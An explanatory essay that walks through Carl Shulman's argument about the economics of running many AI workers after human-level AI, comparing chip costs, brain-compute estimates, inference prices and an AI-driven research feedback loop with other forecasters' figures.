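# Carl Shulman on the economics of running many AI workers after human-level AI

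## Carl Shulman's question and the assumptions behind it

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has spent about two decades thinking about what would happen if computers could do the work that people do. He studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard, then law at New York University. By 2023 he was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He keeps a low profile, and many of his ideas reached the public through other people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him by saying that many earlier guests traced their biggest ideas to him.

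Shulman set out the economics in two interviews. Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, from June 2023, is the first part of an eight-hour conversation and covers how AI could speed up AI research and then spread into factories and robots. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, from 2024, is the first part of a six-hour interview by Rob Wiblin. It returns to the economic argument and covers economists' objections to it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with the full range of human abilities.) In conversation, Shulman rounds his numbers freely and changes his assumptions from one answer to the next, so the steps of his argument have to be put in order before anyone can test them.

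The pace of the change matters to him because it determines how long people have to react. If AI takes twenty years to go from doing a small part of economic and scientific work to doing nearly all of it, governments and developers can watch what happens and correct mistakes, but they mostly cannot if it takes two. His example is the tracking of AI chips. A government that wants the option of regulating advanced AI may need to know where the chips are, and the treaties, equipment and enforcement for that take years to set up. If AI software has by then gone from doubling its capability every year to doubling it every month, a government that starts late has little chance of catching up. Shulman (2009) had already discussed this worry in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, which took up others' claim that the transition could go too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise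 it.

### The argument in outline

The argument is a chain, and each link depends on the one before.

1. AI becomes able to do the work of skilled people, research and management included.
2. An hour of that work costs far less than an hour of a skilled person's time, for which Shulman's usual figure is $100.
3. Since the AI is software, many copies can work at once, up to whatever number the available chips can run.
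4. The copies improve AI software first, then chips, then robots and the rest of industry, and each improvement adds to the workforce that makes the next.

The order in the last step follows from how soon each kind of improvement takes effect. Better software can go onto every existing chip at once, while a better chip design takes months to manufacture and doesn't improve the chips already in use.

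By human-level AI, Shulman means models that can learn every occupation people can learn, in the way that people learn them. These include marketing, management, entrepreneurship, robotics research and the control of robots. This is a demanding premise, and his replies to economists rely heavily on it. When someone objects that a large supply of cheap research would still have to wait for good managers, he answers that managing is a job people do, so an AI that cannot do it falls outside the definition. He told 80,000 Hours that several capable economists who had dismissed very fast growth turned out to be assuming, without noticing, that AI would fail at many jobs. This is only his own account of those conversations, but it shows that whether such AI will exist and what it would do to an economy are separate disputes, neither of which is settled by the definition.

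Shulman expects the acceleration to begin before AI reaches human level. "Human level AI is deep, deep into an intelligence explosion," he told Patel, meaning the feedback in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. A system with no human weaknesses and all the advantages of software would come late in the process. He would watch for the point when AI adds about as much to AI research as the human researchers do, raising their productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. If software progress had been doubling effective compute (the amount of computing available, adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) every eight months, it might then do so every four. The AI could still be clumsy at that stage, because thousands of runs of a weak model, with a majority vote or a search over their answers, might together equal one researcher.

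Patel objected that a research group moves only as fast as its slowest part, and Shulman agreed with much of this. A self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate is worth little, even though it needs no paid driver, because the cost of insurance offsets the savings. The more AI research resembles driving in this respect, the more of the gain comes only once AI can do the whole job.

In 2024 Shulman said it was "more likely than not" that a transition of this general kind would at least clearly begin within 20 years. He gave part of his reasoning in the earlier interview. In the 2000s he had spread his guesses fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude of computation that creating human-level AI might take, from roughly 10^25 operations to 10^35 and beyond, with a brute-force rerun of evolution at the far end. By 2023 spending on AI had risen so fast that he expected the next decade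 or so to cover about half of the remaining range. An even spread then puts about half of the probability in that decade. The even spread is an assumption, and he called it vague. He also pointed out that the scale-up can happen only once, since AI cannot keep taking a larger share of the economy's resources. If it ends without producing the AI he describes, progress slows to the pace of ordinary economic growth.

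### Training, running and copying

Training is the one-time computation that produces a model. The computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is the computation used each time the finished model does some work. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the model. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

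Training an AI system produces a file. Anyone who has the file can load it onto another set of chips and have a second system just as capable as the first. Shulman contrasts this with a child, who has to learn everything from scratch because nobody can connect a child to a fibre-optic cable and get a productive adult. Each human researcher with a doctorate needs about 20 years of education, whereas a developer trains an AI system once, however many workers run from it. Shulman can therefore treat the number of AI workers as depending on the number of chips. In the simplest version, doubling the number of computers doubles the number of copies, and the copies can do different jobs.

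### The brain as a yardstick

Human-level AI workers did not exist in 2023 or 2024, so Shulman used the human brain as a guide to how many chips one would need. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. He told 80,000 Hours that Nvidia's H100, a GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs) that then sold for about $30,000, performs roughly as many operations per second as a brain but has less memory.

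A model the size of a brain would not fit on one chip because a single chip has too little memory. Shulman proposes pooling chips. Together, 1,000 GPUs have enough memory to hold one very large model and enough computing power to apply it thousands of times as often as a single brain would. The average may still be about one brain equivalent per chip, but a buyer can't get one worker by buying one chip. The buyer needs the whole cluster and enough work to keep all of it busy.

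In a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI made a similar count. With 68 billion neurons, about 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, a brain-sized model takes up 68 terabytes. Holding it would take about 960 GPUs, close to Shulman's thousand, or some $24 million of chips. But the engineer also assumed that every connection needs updating 1,000 times a second. The cluster then has only about twenty times the operations that one brain requires, so each brain equivalent costs about $1.2 million in chips, forty times Shulman's figure. Byrnes replied that there is no need to copy the brain connection by connection, and that counting connections probably overstates the brain's storage a hundredfold or more. Neither estimate rests on a working system, and the answer depends heavily on assumptions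 that nobody has been able to check.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods for his report, which Open Philanthropy published. He puts most weight on a method that counts signals between neurons, and his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), goes through the arithmetic. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

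An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic common in AI work, so Shulman's comparison matches Carlsmith's central figure. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, one H100 would perform as many operations as a hundred brains, while at the high end it would take a hundred H100s to match one brain. The less likely figure of 10^21 would require a million. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that the science is far from settled and that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers. Any estimate of the cost per AI worker that starts from the brain is subject to this uncertainty.

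Even a precise figure for the brain's computation would leave open what a computer with the same capacity could do, because that also depends on its software. Carlsmith compares his method to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge already across the river, which is made of steel. With luck, the builder learns that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not how few would do or how to build the bridge. Similarly, the brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for human abilities given the right program, and Carlsmith repeats that this program may be very hard to create. By Shulman's reckoning, the H100s of 2024 could perform enough operations, but no software then available made one of them into a human-level worker. Shulman acknowledges that the ability of a brain equivalent depends on the best software in existence. Some tasks also need far less computation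 than a comparison with the brain suggests. Brains are so badly suited to arithmetic that a trivial amount of computing now replaces millions of the clerks who once did it for a living.

### Spare hardware and the 2010 argument

Shulman had worked on the relation between hardware and software long before either interview. In October 2010 he and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, gave a talk at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010), starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that computers will pass the brain's processing power within a few decades, that the software will follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each part of that forecast implies about how fast later developments would come.

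This account follows Sandberg's (2010) wording in *Why early singularities are softer*, which summarized the talk the day after. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as anyone can afford a computer large enough to run it, and it will use that computer's full capacity. Little hardware will be left for more copies, so growth at the start can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If software is the bottleneck and the missing ideas take decades to arrive, hardware will keep improving in the meantime. When somebody finally writes the program, there will be many machines far larger than the program needs, a "hardware overhang", and a great many copies can start work almost at once. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be fairly gradual and a late one sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth one.

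Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, does not fit either case well. Leading developers have trained their models on about as much hardware as they could get, which looks like the first case. But training a model takes vastly more hardware than running it, whereas the first case implies few copies only if the two take about the same amount. Once training ends, the developers can use all of those chips to run the model, so an overhang appears even when hardware was the limit all along.

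Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which thanks Shulman for discussion, estimates how many copies of a model could run on the computation used to train it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy uses 10^14 per second. The training computation could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to several hundred million copies for a year each. The figure for running a copy comes from brain-based estimates and is as uncertain as they are. If a copy needed 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the same computation could run about 300,000 copies for a year, still more workers than most companies employ. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same point about real data centres in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says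 that the resources used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it.

The surplus shrinks if the model needs a lot of computing each time it works. From late 2024 developers began to get better answers by letting models reason at length before replying, which moves part of the cost from training to running. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if the first human-level systems get their abilities from using a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can take on only one per cent as many tasks on the first day. Each further tenfold increase could also raise the cost of the work by up to ten times, perhaps enough that the first such systems cost more than the people they match. Shulman's early systems, run thousands of times over to equal one researcher, would be expensive in the same way. The start would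 then look more like Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which few copies are available and growth depends on more chips or more efficient software. Ord sees an advantage in such a period, because safety researchers could study human-level systems, and political leaders could see them demonstrated, before they were cheap enough to transform the economy.

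## What an hour of AI work would cost compared with a human wage

Shulman makes one claim about what AI work would cost on chips that a company could buy in 2024, and another about how cheap that work could become if computers used as little energy as brains do. The implied costs differ several hundredfold, and only the claim about existing chips is relevant to what an employer might pay soon after human-level AI arrives.

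Shulman calculates a machine's payback time, meaning how long it must work before the value of its output equals its purchase price. He supposes that a $30,000 H100 runs software doing work for which an employer would otherwise pay $100 an hour. The owner would recover the price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running.

The claim about physical limits starts from the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of that power costs a fifth of a cent. 80,000 Hours introduces the interview by describing a world in which one cent of electricity buys advice or research that would now cost hundreds of dollars. A cent would run a 20-watt worker for five hours, which would be worth $500 at Shulman's rate of $100 an hour. The brain shows that 20 watts can be enough, but engineers may not reach that efficiency soon, and present chips are far from it.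 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. That is about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, as much as 80 brains use.

Shulman uses the brain's 20 watts mainly to estimate how much AI labour the Earth's energy could eventually support. A million watts per person would run 50,000 brain equivalents, and he values their yearly work at more than $50 billion. His inputs actually give $43.8 billion, because he rounded the yearly value of each brain equivalent up from $876,000 to a million dollars. The rounding is harmless, but his use of today's wages matters more, because nobody could charge those wages for so much labour.

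### Why $100 an hour

The yearly figure is $100 multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of those hours, so much of the AI worker's advantage comes from working continuously. It doesn't sleep, and it spends no years in education or retirement.

Shulman thinks the hourly value of a brain equivalent should be at least what the most skilled people earn, not the average wage, because every copy runs the best software in existence. By his account, millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, many of them managers, engineers, lawyers or doctors, and a few earn more than $1,000. He told Patel that an AI worker would also have far more training than any person and would concentrate on its task as only the most motivated people do. An employer would pay millions of dollars a year for someone with a thousand years of experience with TensorFlow, a software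 library for building neural networks, but no such person exists. He guessed that one GPU running human-level software might do the work of 40 existing researchers. The longer week accounts for a factor of about four, so the other factor of ten has to come from better work.

Employers pay such people $100 an hour while they are scarce, and the millionth extra lawyer would earn less than the first. Shulman's example is the arithmetic clerks used to do. Computers now do billions of times as much of it, but its value has not grown a billionfold because the other inputs needed to make use of it did not keep pace. He thinks human-level AI would avoid this problem because it would supply every kind of labour at once, much as a larger population does. The first chips put to work would barely affect wages, so their 300-hour payback does not depend on this argument, but the payback on the hundred-millionth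 chip does.

### How many chips one worker could occupy

The payback calculation assigns one AI worker to each chip. It would be useful to check how many chips an AI worker could use before it cost as much as the person it replaces, but Shulman does not do this.

New Carlisle's capital costs are $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which covers more than the $30,000 chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, or 35,040 hours, they come to $1.43 an hour. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 16 cents, for a total of about $1.60. At that rate, running roughly 60 chips costs as much as a human paid $100 an hour. Interest, staff and repairs would raise the cost, and a company that rents its chips must also cover the owner's profit. The break-even number is 50 chips at $2 per chip-hour and 25 at $4.

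The table applies the $1.60 to the estimates of a brain's computing needs from the discussion of Carlsmith and Byrnes above.

| Hardware occupied by one worker | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| 0.01 chip (low end of Carlsmith's main range) | 1.6 cents |
| 1 chip (Shulman's assumption) | $1.60 |
| 48 chips (the chip engineer's estimate) | $77 |
| 100 chips (high end of Carlsmith's main range) | $160 |
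| 1,000 chips | $1,600 |

Most of the other inputs matter much less. If electricity cost three times as much, the break-even number would fall from about 60 chips to a little over 50. If the AI replaced someone paid $30 an hour, the break-even number would be 19. Idle time matters more. An AI worker with nothing to do outside office hours would cost about $6.40 for each hour of use, which lowers the break-even number to 16. But the hardware needed for one worker varies by a factor of 10,000 within Carlsmith's main range. Shulman's conclusion that AI work would be cheap therefore depends mostly on how efficiently the software uses the chips. If a worker needed 50 chips instead of the one he assumes, the AI would still cost roughly as much as a person, but at 1,000 chips it would cost far more.

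### The first systems could be expensive

An error of that size is possible on Shulman's own account, since the weak early AIs he describes need thousands of runs to equal one worker. If a thousand simultaneous runs each needed a whole chip, together they would cost $1,600 an hour, sixteen times the wage. If a hundred runs fitted on one chip, the thousand runs would cost $16 an hour. His prediction of cheap labour applies to later, fully human-level systems, which might also be expensive when they first appear.

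Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, works through such a case in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He starts with OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing, about $5 billion or $570,000 an hour, and assumes it triples every year, reaching about $15 million an hour after three years. He also assumes that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, or $3,000. The budget would then pay for 5,000 AI workers at a time. Each works about four times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal about 20,000 human workers. Earlier estimates, including Karnofsky's, were in the tens or hundreds of millions.

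Greenblatt adds that a company in this position might not want to run its best AI much, because a larger number of weaker AI workers could be worth more for the same money. When costs fell, the company would have abundant expert-level labour, and it might be able to run an AI substantially better than any expert for what expert-level AI used to cost. He thinks the expensive phase could last three months or less.

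In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, an essay from December 2025, Ord looked for signs of the same problem in existing systems. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents on software tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord took a METR chart of the horizon each agent reached at different levels of spending and divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost comparable to a wage.

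The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. At their most economical point, the agents' hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what an agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence of exponentially rising hourly costs at the frontier, which would mean that agents can complete longer tasks than they can do economically. He also warned that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, that the true prices might be several times lower, and that the chart covered few models.

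Another reason to think these costs are too high is that the spending on the chart is a limit that applies to every task. Raising it lets an agent finish some tasks much longer than its horizon, and those successes push the horizon up a little. Ord's division then counts the budget needed for a four-hour task as the cost of a task of an hour and a half. In METR's records of individual runs, priced at public rates, the median cost was much lower, about $1.29 when GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours. Across successive leading models, successes near the 50 per cent horizon cost around 3 per cent of human pay, with no upward trend. These numbers are too low, since agents are more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but the gap is so large that Ord's figures are weak evidence that agents cost as much as engineers.

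Neither calculation includes the cost of checking whether the agent succeeded. Suppose that an attempt at a one-hour task costs $13, that half of attempts succeed, and that an engineer needs 15 minutes, or $30 of paid time, to check each one. A correct result then costs $86 on average, against $120 for having the engineer do the task. That assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic if the agent keeps making the same mistake. Even if the AI were free, checking would still cost $60 per correct result, so computing can quickly stop being the main expense when AI workers are unreliable.

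Agents have improved greatly since those models, but reliability still limits what they can replace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two in the title had the highest scores on its general index of AI capability.

Estimates of revenue and agent numbers also give a rough cost for an hour of a leading agent's time in late 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that if a fifth of the computing power produced from 2025 through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The full report, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the same hardware would run between 33 million and 171 million leading agents at once. Dividing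 the revenue by a fifth of those agents' hours in a year gives between $9 and $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. In an hour, an agent may do several hours of human work or nothing usable. Still, an hour of running a top agent seems to cost much more than the $1.60 in Shulman's one-chip case and less than his $100.

### Falling prices for a fixed ability

High prices at the frontier do not last long. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

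Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 per cent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

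Falling prices are compatible with expensive frontier models because the price that falls is for a fixed job, while the frontier price is for the best model available. If the first AI able to do a certain job costs $1,000 an hour and the price falls 13-fold a year, the same job costs $77 an hour a year later. By then a newer model can do a harder job, perhaps again for $1,000 an hour, so a customer who always wants the best model saves nothing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while much of the progress at the top came from models that cost more to run. Epoch AI made a similar point in reply to Ord, whose models were all state of the art when they came out. The cost of running such models can be high in the short run, but developers soon train smaller models to match them, partly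 by having the smaller models learn from the larger ones' reasoning.

Human-level work is a fixed target, so once some system has reached it, the falling price is the relevant one for Shulman. A system that began at ten times the human cost would match it after about 11 months if the price fell 13-fold a year, or after six to seven months if it fell 75-fold. Greenblatt's figure of three months would require the price to fall 10,000-fold a year. He expects AI to be speeding up its own development by then, but no one has measured a decline nearly that fast.

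The price of reaching a benchmark score is also only a rough guide to the price of completing a job. Quartz (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write, which customers pay for) as ordinary chat and code reasoning. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, the price of AI services fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Even the quality-adjusted decline is far slower than Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure, probably in part because Zhu's index covers prices across the market while they follow the cheapest way to reach each score. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.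 When Zhu left out those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated yearly change in price moved by 0.49 log points, about two thirds the size of the decline.

### Running cost and market price

Calculations based on chip costs give the cost of running an AI worker, but customers pay the market price, which can be much higher while chips are scarce. If a chip costs $1.60 an hour to own and run, and a company can use it to replace $100 of labour, rival companies will bid far more than $1.60 to use it.

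Shulman allows for this by supposing that the chip's price rises tenfold. An H100 at $300,000 would pay for itself after 3,000 hours, or about four months. In the break-even example, a chip-hour would then cost about $9.30, and an AI worker would cost as much as a person when it used 11 chips rather than 60.

On his own assumptions, the price could go much higher. A chip that replaced $100 of labour every hour for four years would produce $3.5 million of work, more than 100 times its price. Buyers would not bid quite that much, because they would expect chip prices and wages to fall, but his argument doesn't limit the increase to ten times. If the price did approach the value of the work, employers would save little by replacing people, and most of the gain would go to whoever owned or made the chips. AI labour would then sell for much more than it cost to produce. The high price would also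 move AI workers from ordinary jobs into the most profitable ones.

The market of 2026 shows some of this. In May, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Also in May, Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) expected a chip shortage to last another 12 to 18 months, and the large cloud companies' profit margins to widen because the cost of producing each token would keep falling. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply, with chips selling for tens of thousands of dollars each. Shulman gave the same range in 2024, so scarcity has not yet raised chip prices anywhere near tenfold.

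Scarcity can also end. Li and Bye point out that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents that the new chips could run. The price could then fall below the $1.60, because most of that sum is the purchase price, which the owner has already paid. An owner with spare chips is better off renting them out for anything above the cost of electricity and upkeep than leaving them idle. In the example above, the electricity costs 16 cents an hour.

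## How many AI workers existing chips could run, and what they would do for AI research

Cheap AI workers can transform an economy only if there are very many of them. In 2023 Shulman gave Patel two estimates of how many there could be, one based on chip production and one on the size of future training runs.

Shulman estimated that existing factories produced tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If each ran human-level software and did the work of 40 or more researchers, the AI research workforce would grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Ten million chips, for example, would do the work of at least 400 million researchers. But factories were not making that many AI chips at the time. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that production was equivalent to about 2 million H100s in 2023 and 5 million in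 2024, and forecasts 25 million for 2026. Shulman may have meant the number factories could make if they gave up other products, which he thought would allow more than a tenfold increase.

Longer hours account for only about a fourfold gain, so the remaining factor of ten in the total of 40 is a judgement about quality. Shulman thinks some researchers already contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee, so a tenfold gain is not absurd, but nobody can measure it for AI that doesn't exist. Counting only the longer hours, ten million chips would do the work of about 40 million people, still around a thousand times the workforce he started from.

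The other estimate is that the computing behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens to hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. This figure counts the minds, not the number of people whose work they could do. It also depends on whether the money buys the chips or only pays for their use during the run. A developer that spends $200 billion on H100s at $30,000 each gets fewer than 7 million chips. If the $200 billion instead pays for four months of use at the $1.60 an hour calculated above, the run uses about 43 million chips. Running hundreds of millions of minds would require better chips or models that need less computing than a brain. Shulman expected models to need less, because an AI with the equivalent of a million years of education could be smaller than a brain and just as capable.

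Shulman expected developers to run models of different sizes rather than millions of identical copies. A larger model used fewer times usually does better than a smaller one used more often, so developers would use some of their computing power to run larger models. Very large models would act as researchers and managers and pass easy tasks to models perhaps a hundredth their size.

### Counting tokens instead of brains

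In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's potential AI workforce from how much text its models could produce. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so those chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave 20 trillion tokens a day, and the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

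Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

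Shulman's method gives a much smaller number for the same hardware. If each brain takes 10^15 operations per second, 10^25 operations a day can run about 116,000 brains, or one for every four chips. His estimate of one brain per H100 assumes that the chip runs at full speed, whereas Epoch AI assumes that chips running models reach 5 to 30 per cent of full speed. Epoch AI says the brain-based count is around 500 times smaller than its own, but its figures differ by a factor of about 70. The real gap is closer to 20, because a brain equivalent running all day covers three eight-hour shifts.

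Dean's forecast, from April 2025, is based on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, which often limits how quickly a model generates text. He expected the leading AI company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing. His more detailed table has 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens a second each, which is well under half as many tokens in total. That comes to about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025. Dean still expected those copies to multiply the pace of AI research 2,000-fold, almost entirely because of how capable he assumed each one would be.

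The number of AI workers also depends on how fast each one runs. Dean estimates that a thousand of the specialised chips he expected in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster arrangement produces only about a fifteenth as much text, but it may be better when each step of a project has to wait for the one before. Shulman doubts that elapsed time matters as much as people suppose, and adds that AI could run 10 or 100 times as fast as a person anyway. Unreliability also reduces the useful workforce, to at most half the nominal one if half of all attempts fail.

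Developers' chip stocks have grown about as fast as Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If growth was steady over 2025, OpenAI averaged about 900,000 that year, compared with Dean's forecast of a million. Five leading developers then used about 6.1 million in total, ranging from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. If all of those chips ran models at the speeds Epoch AI assumed in 2025, they would supply about 1.5 million brain equivalents. However, OpenAI used only about half of its computing that year to serve customers, and the rest for research and training.

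### Why computers have not already sped up growth

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Shulman why economic growth had stayed flat or fallen over 50 years while computing improved enormously. Shulman replied that computers had added very little to the world's total capacity for thought. If each H100 counts as one brain, 10 million new ones a year add about an eighth of 1 per cent to the 8 billion human brains. Earlier computers, he said, were closer to the brains of ants or flukeworms, and nobody would expect the economy to double if the number of those doubled.

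Computers could also do only a small share of the tasks in the economy, so the benefit of adding more was soon limited by a shortage of the other things they work with. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or 15 per cent. He expects each doubling to eventually at least double revenue, as AI becomes able to replace people in all kinds of work.

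He gave no source for the one-fifth, and revenue understates what users gain when prices fall. But the fraction makes his view testable, because it should climb well before AI can do everything. By Dean's figures, OpenAI's revenue rose about fourfold from 2023 to 2024 and its computing nearly fourfold, a ratio of about one. But a young company can grow that way by finding its first customers, so the industry's ratio may be much lower.

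The comparison with 8 billion human brains also suggests why Shulman expects the effect to appear first in AI research. Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, which would add little more than 1 per cent to that number, even at full speed. But the leading AI developers have only about 10,000 employees between them, by Epoch AI's count, so AI workers running on a tiny part of that hardware could outnumber them.

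### The research loop

Whether more researchers would speed up progress depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Shulman takes his figures for hardware from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period they studied, the amount of computing a dollar buys rose a million-fold (19.9 doublings), while the research labour behind it rose 18-fold (4.2 doublings). Each doubling of labour therefore went with about 4.8 doublings of computing per dollar. The annual growth rates Patel quoted from the same paper, 35 per cent for chips and 7 per cent for researchers, give 4.4 doublings.

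Each doubling of computing took about 16 per cent more research effort than the one before. The industry had to keep hiring to maintain its pace, because better chips did not produce more engineers. If AI did the research, each doubling would also double the number of workers, while the next doubling would need only about 16 per cent more work.

Shulman expects the loop to begin with software, which improves faster than hardware. He supposes that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the last. If each doubling also doubles the AI labour that the same chips can supply, the next one takes about 0.63 to 0.68 times as long (1.25/2 to 1.35/2). The table starts from the eight-month doubling time that he used for software in 2023.

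| Doubling of software efficiency | If each takes 25% more effort | If each takes 35% more effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 5 months | 5.4 months |
| Third | 3.1 months | 3.6 months |
| Fifth | 1.2 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenth | 4 days | 7 days |
| All ten | 21 months | 24 months |

If every doubling took eight months, ten doublings would take 80 months. If AI had already cut the doubling time to four months when the loop began, every figure in the table would halve. The arithmetic also allows infinitely many doublings within about two years, which is impossible. Shulman expects the process to slow as software approaches the best the hardware permits, though only after AI has become "wildly" superintelligent.

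The calculation assumes that AI does nearly all of the research, since otherwise doubling the AI labour would not double the workforce. It also assumes that research gets harder at a steady rate and that improvements are used immediately. The tenth doubling would take a week or less, whereas Dean estimates that a large training run in 2024 took about four months. Some improvements speed up an existing model without retraining, but others require a new model, and the pace could not stay this fast if many improvements were of the second kind.

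Labour is also the only scarce input in the calculation, although researchers need computing to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. If software doubles the AI labour but the computing for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by only 41 per cent. Each doubling then takes 88 to 95 per cent as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 49 to 65 months, so progress still accelerates, but not explosively. Progress would slow down if each doubling needed over 41 per cent more effort than the last. Better software may also reduce the computing that experiments need, which would restore some of the speed.

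### Bottlenecks and the limits of growth

Patel said that testing a new idea might mean spending $10 million on a small training run, and that no amount of clever labour would make that feedback quick. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, but said that AI researchers would rely more on small networks and on short mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This helps only if what works on a small model also works on a large one.

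Even Dean, who forecasts extremely fast progress, takes the bottleneck into account. In his forecast, the share of the leading company's computing used for experiments rises from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in late 2027, while the share used to run AI researchers stops at 6 per cent. He reasons that above that share, the company would have plenty of researchers but too little computing for their experiments.

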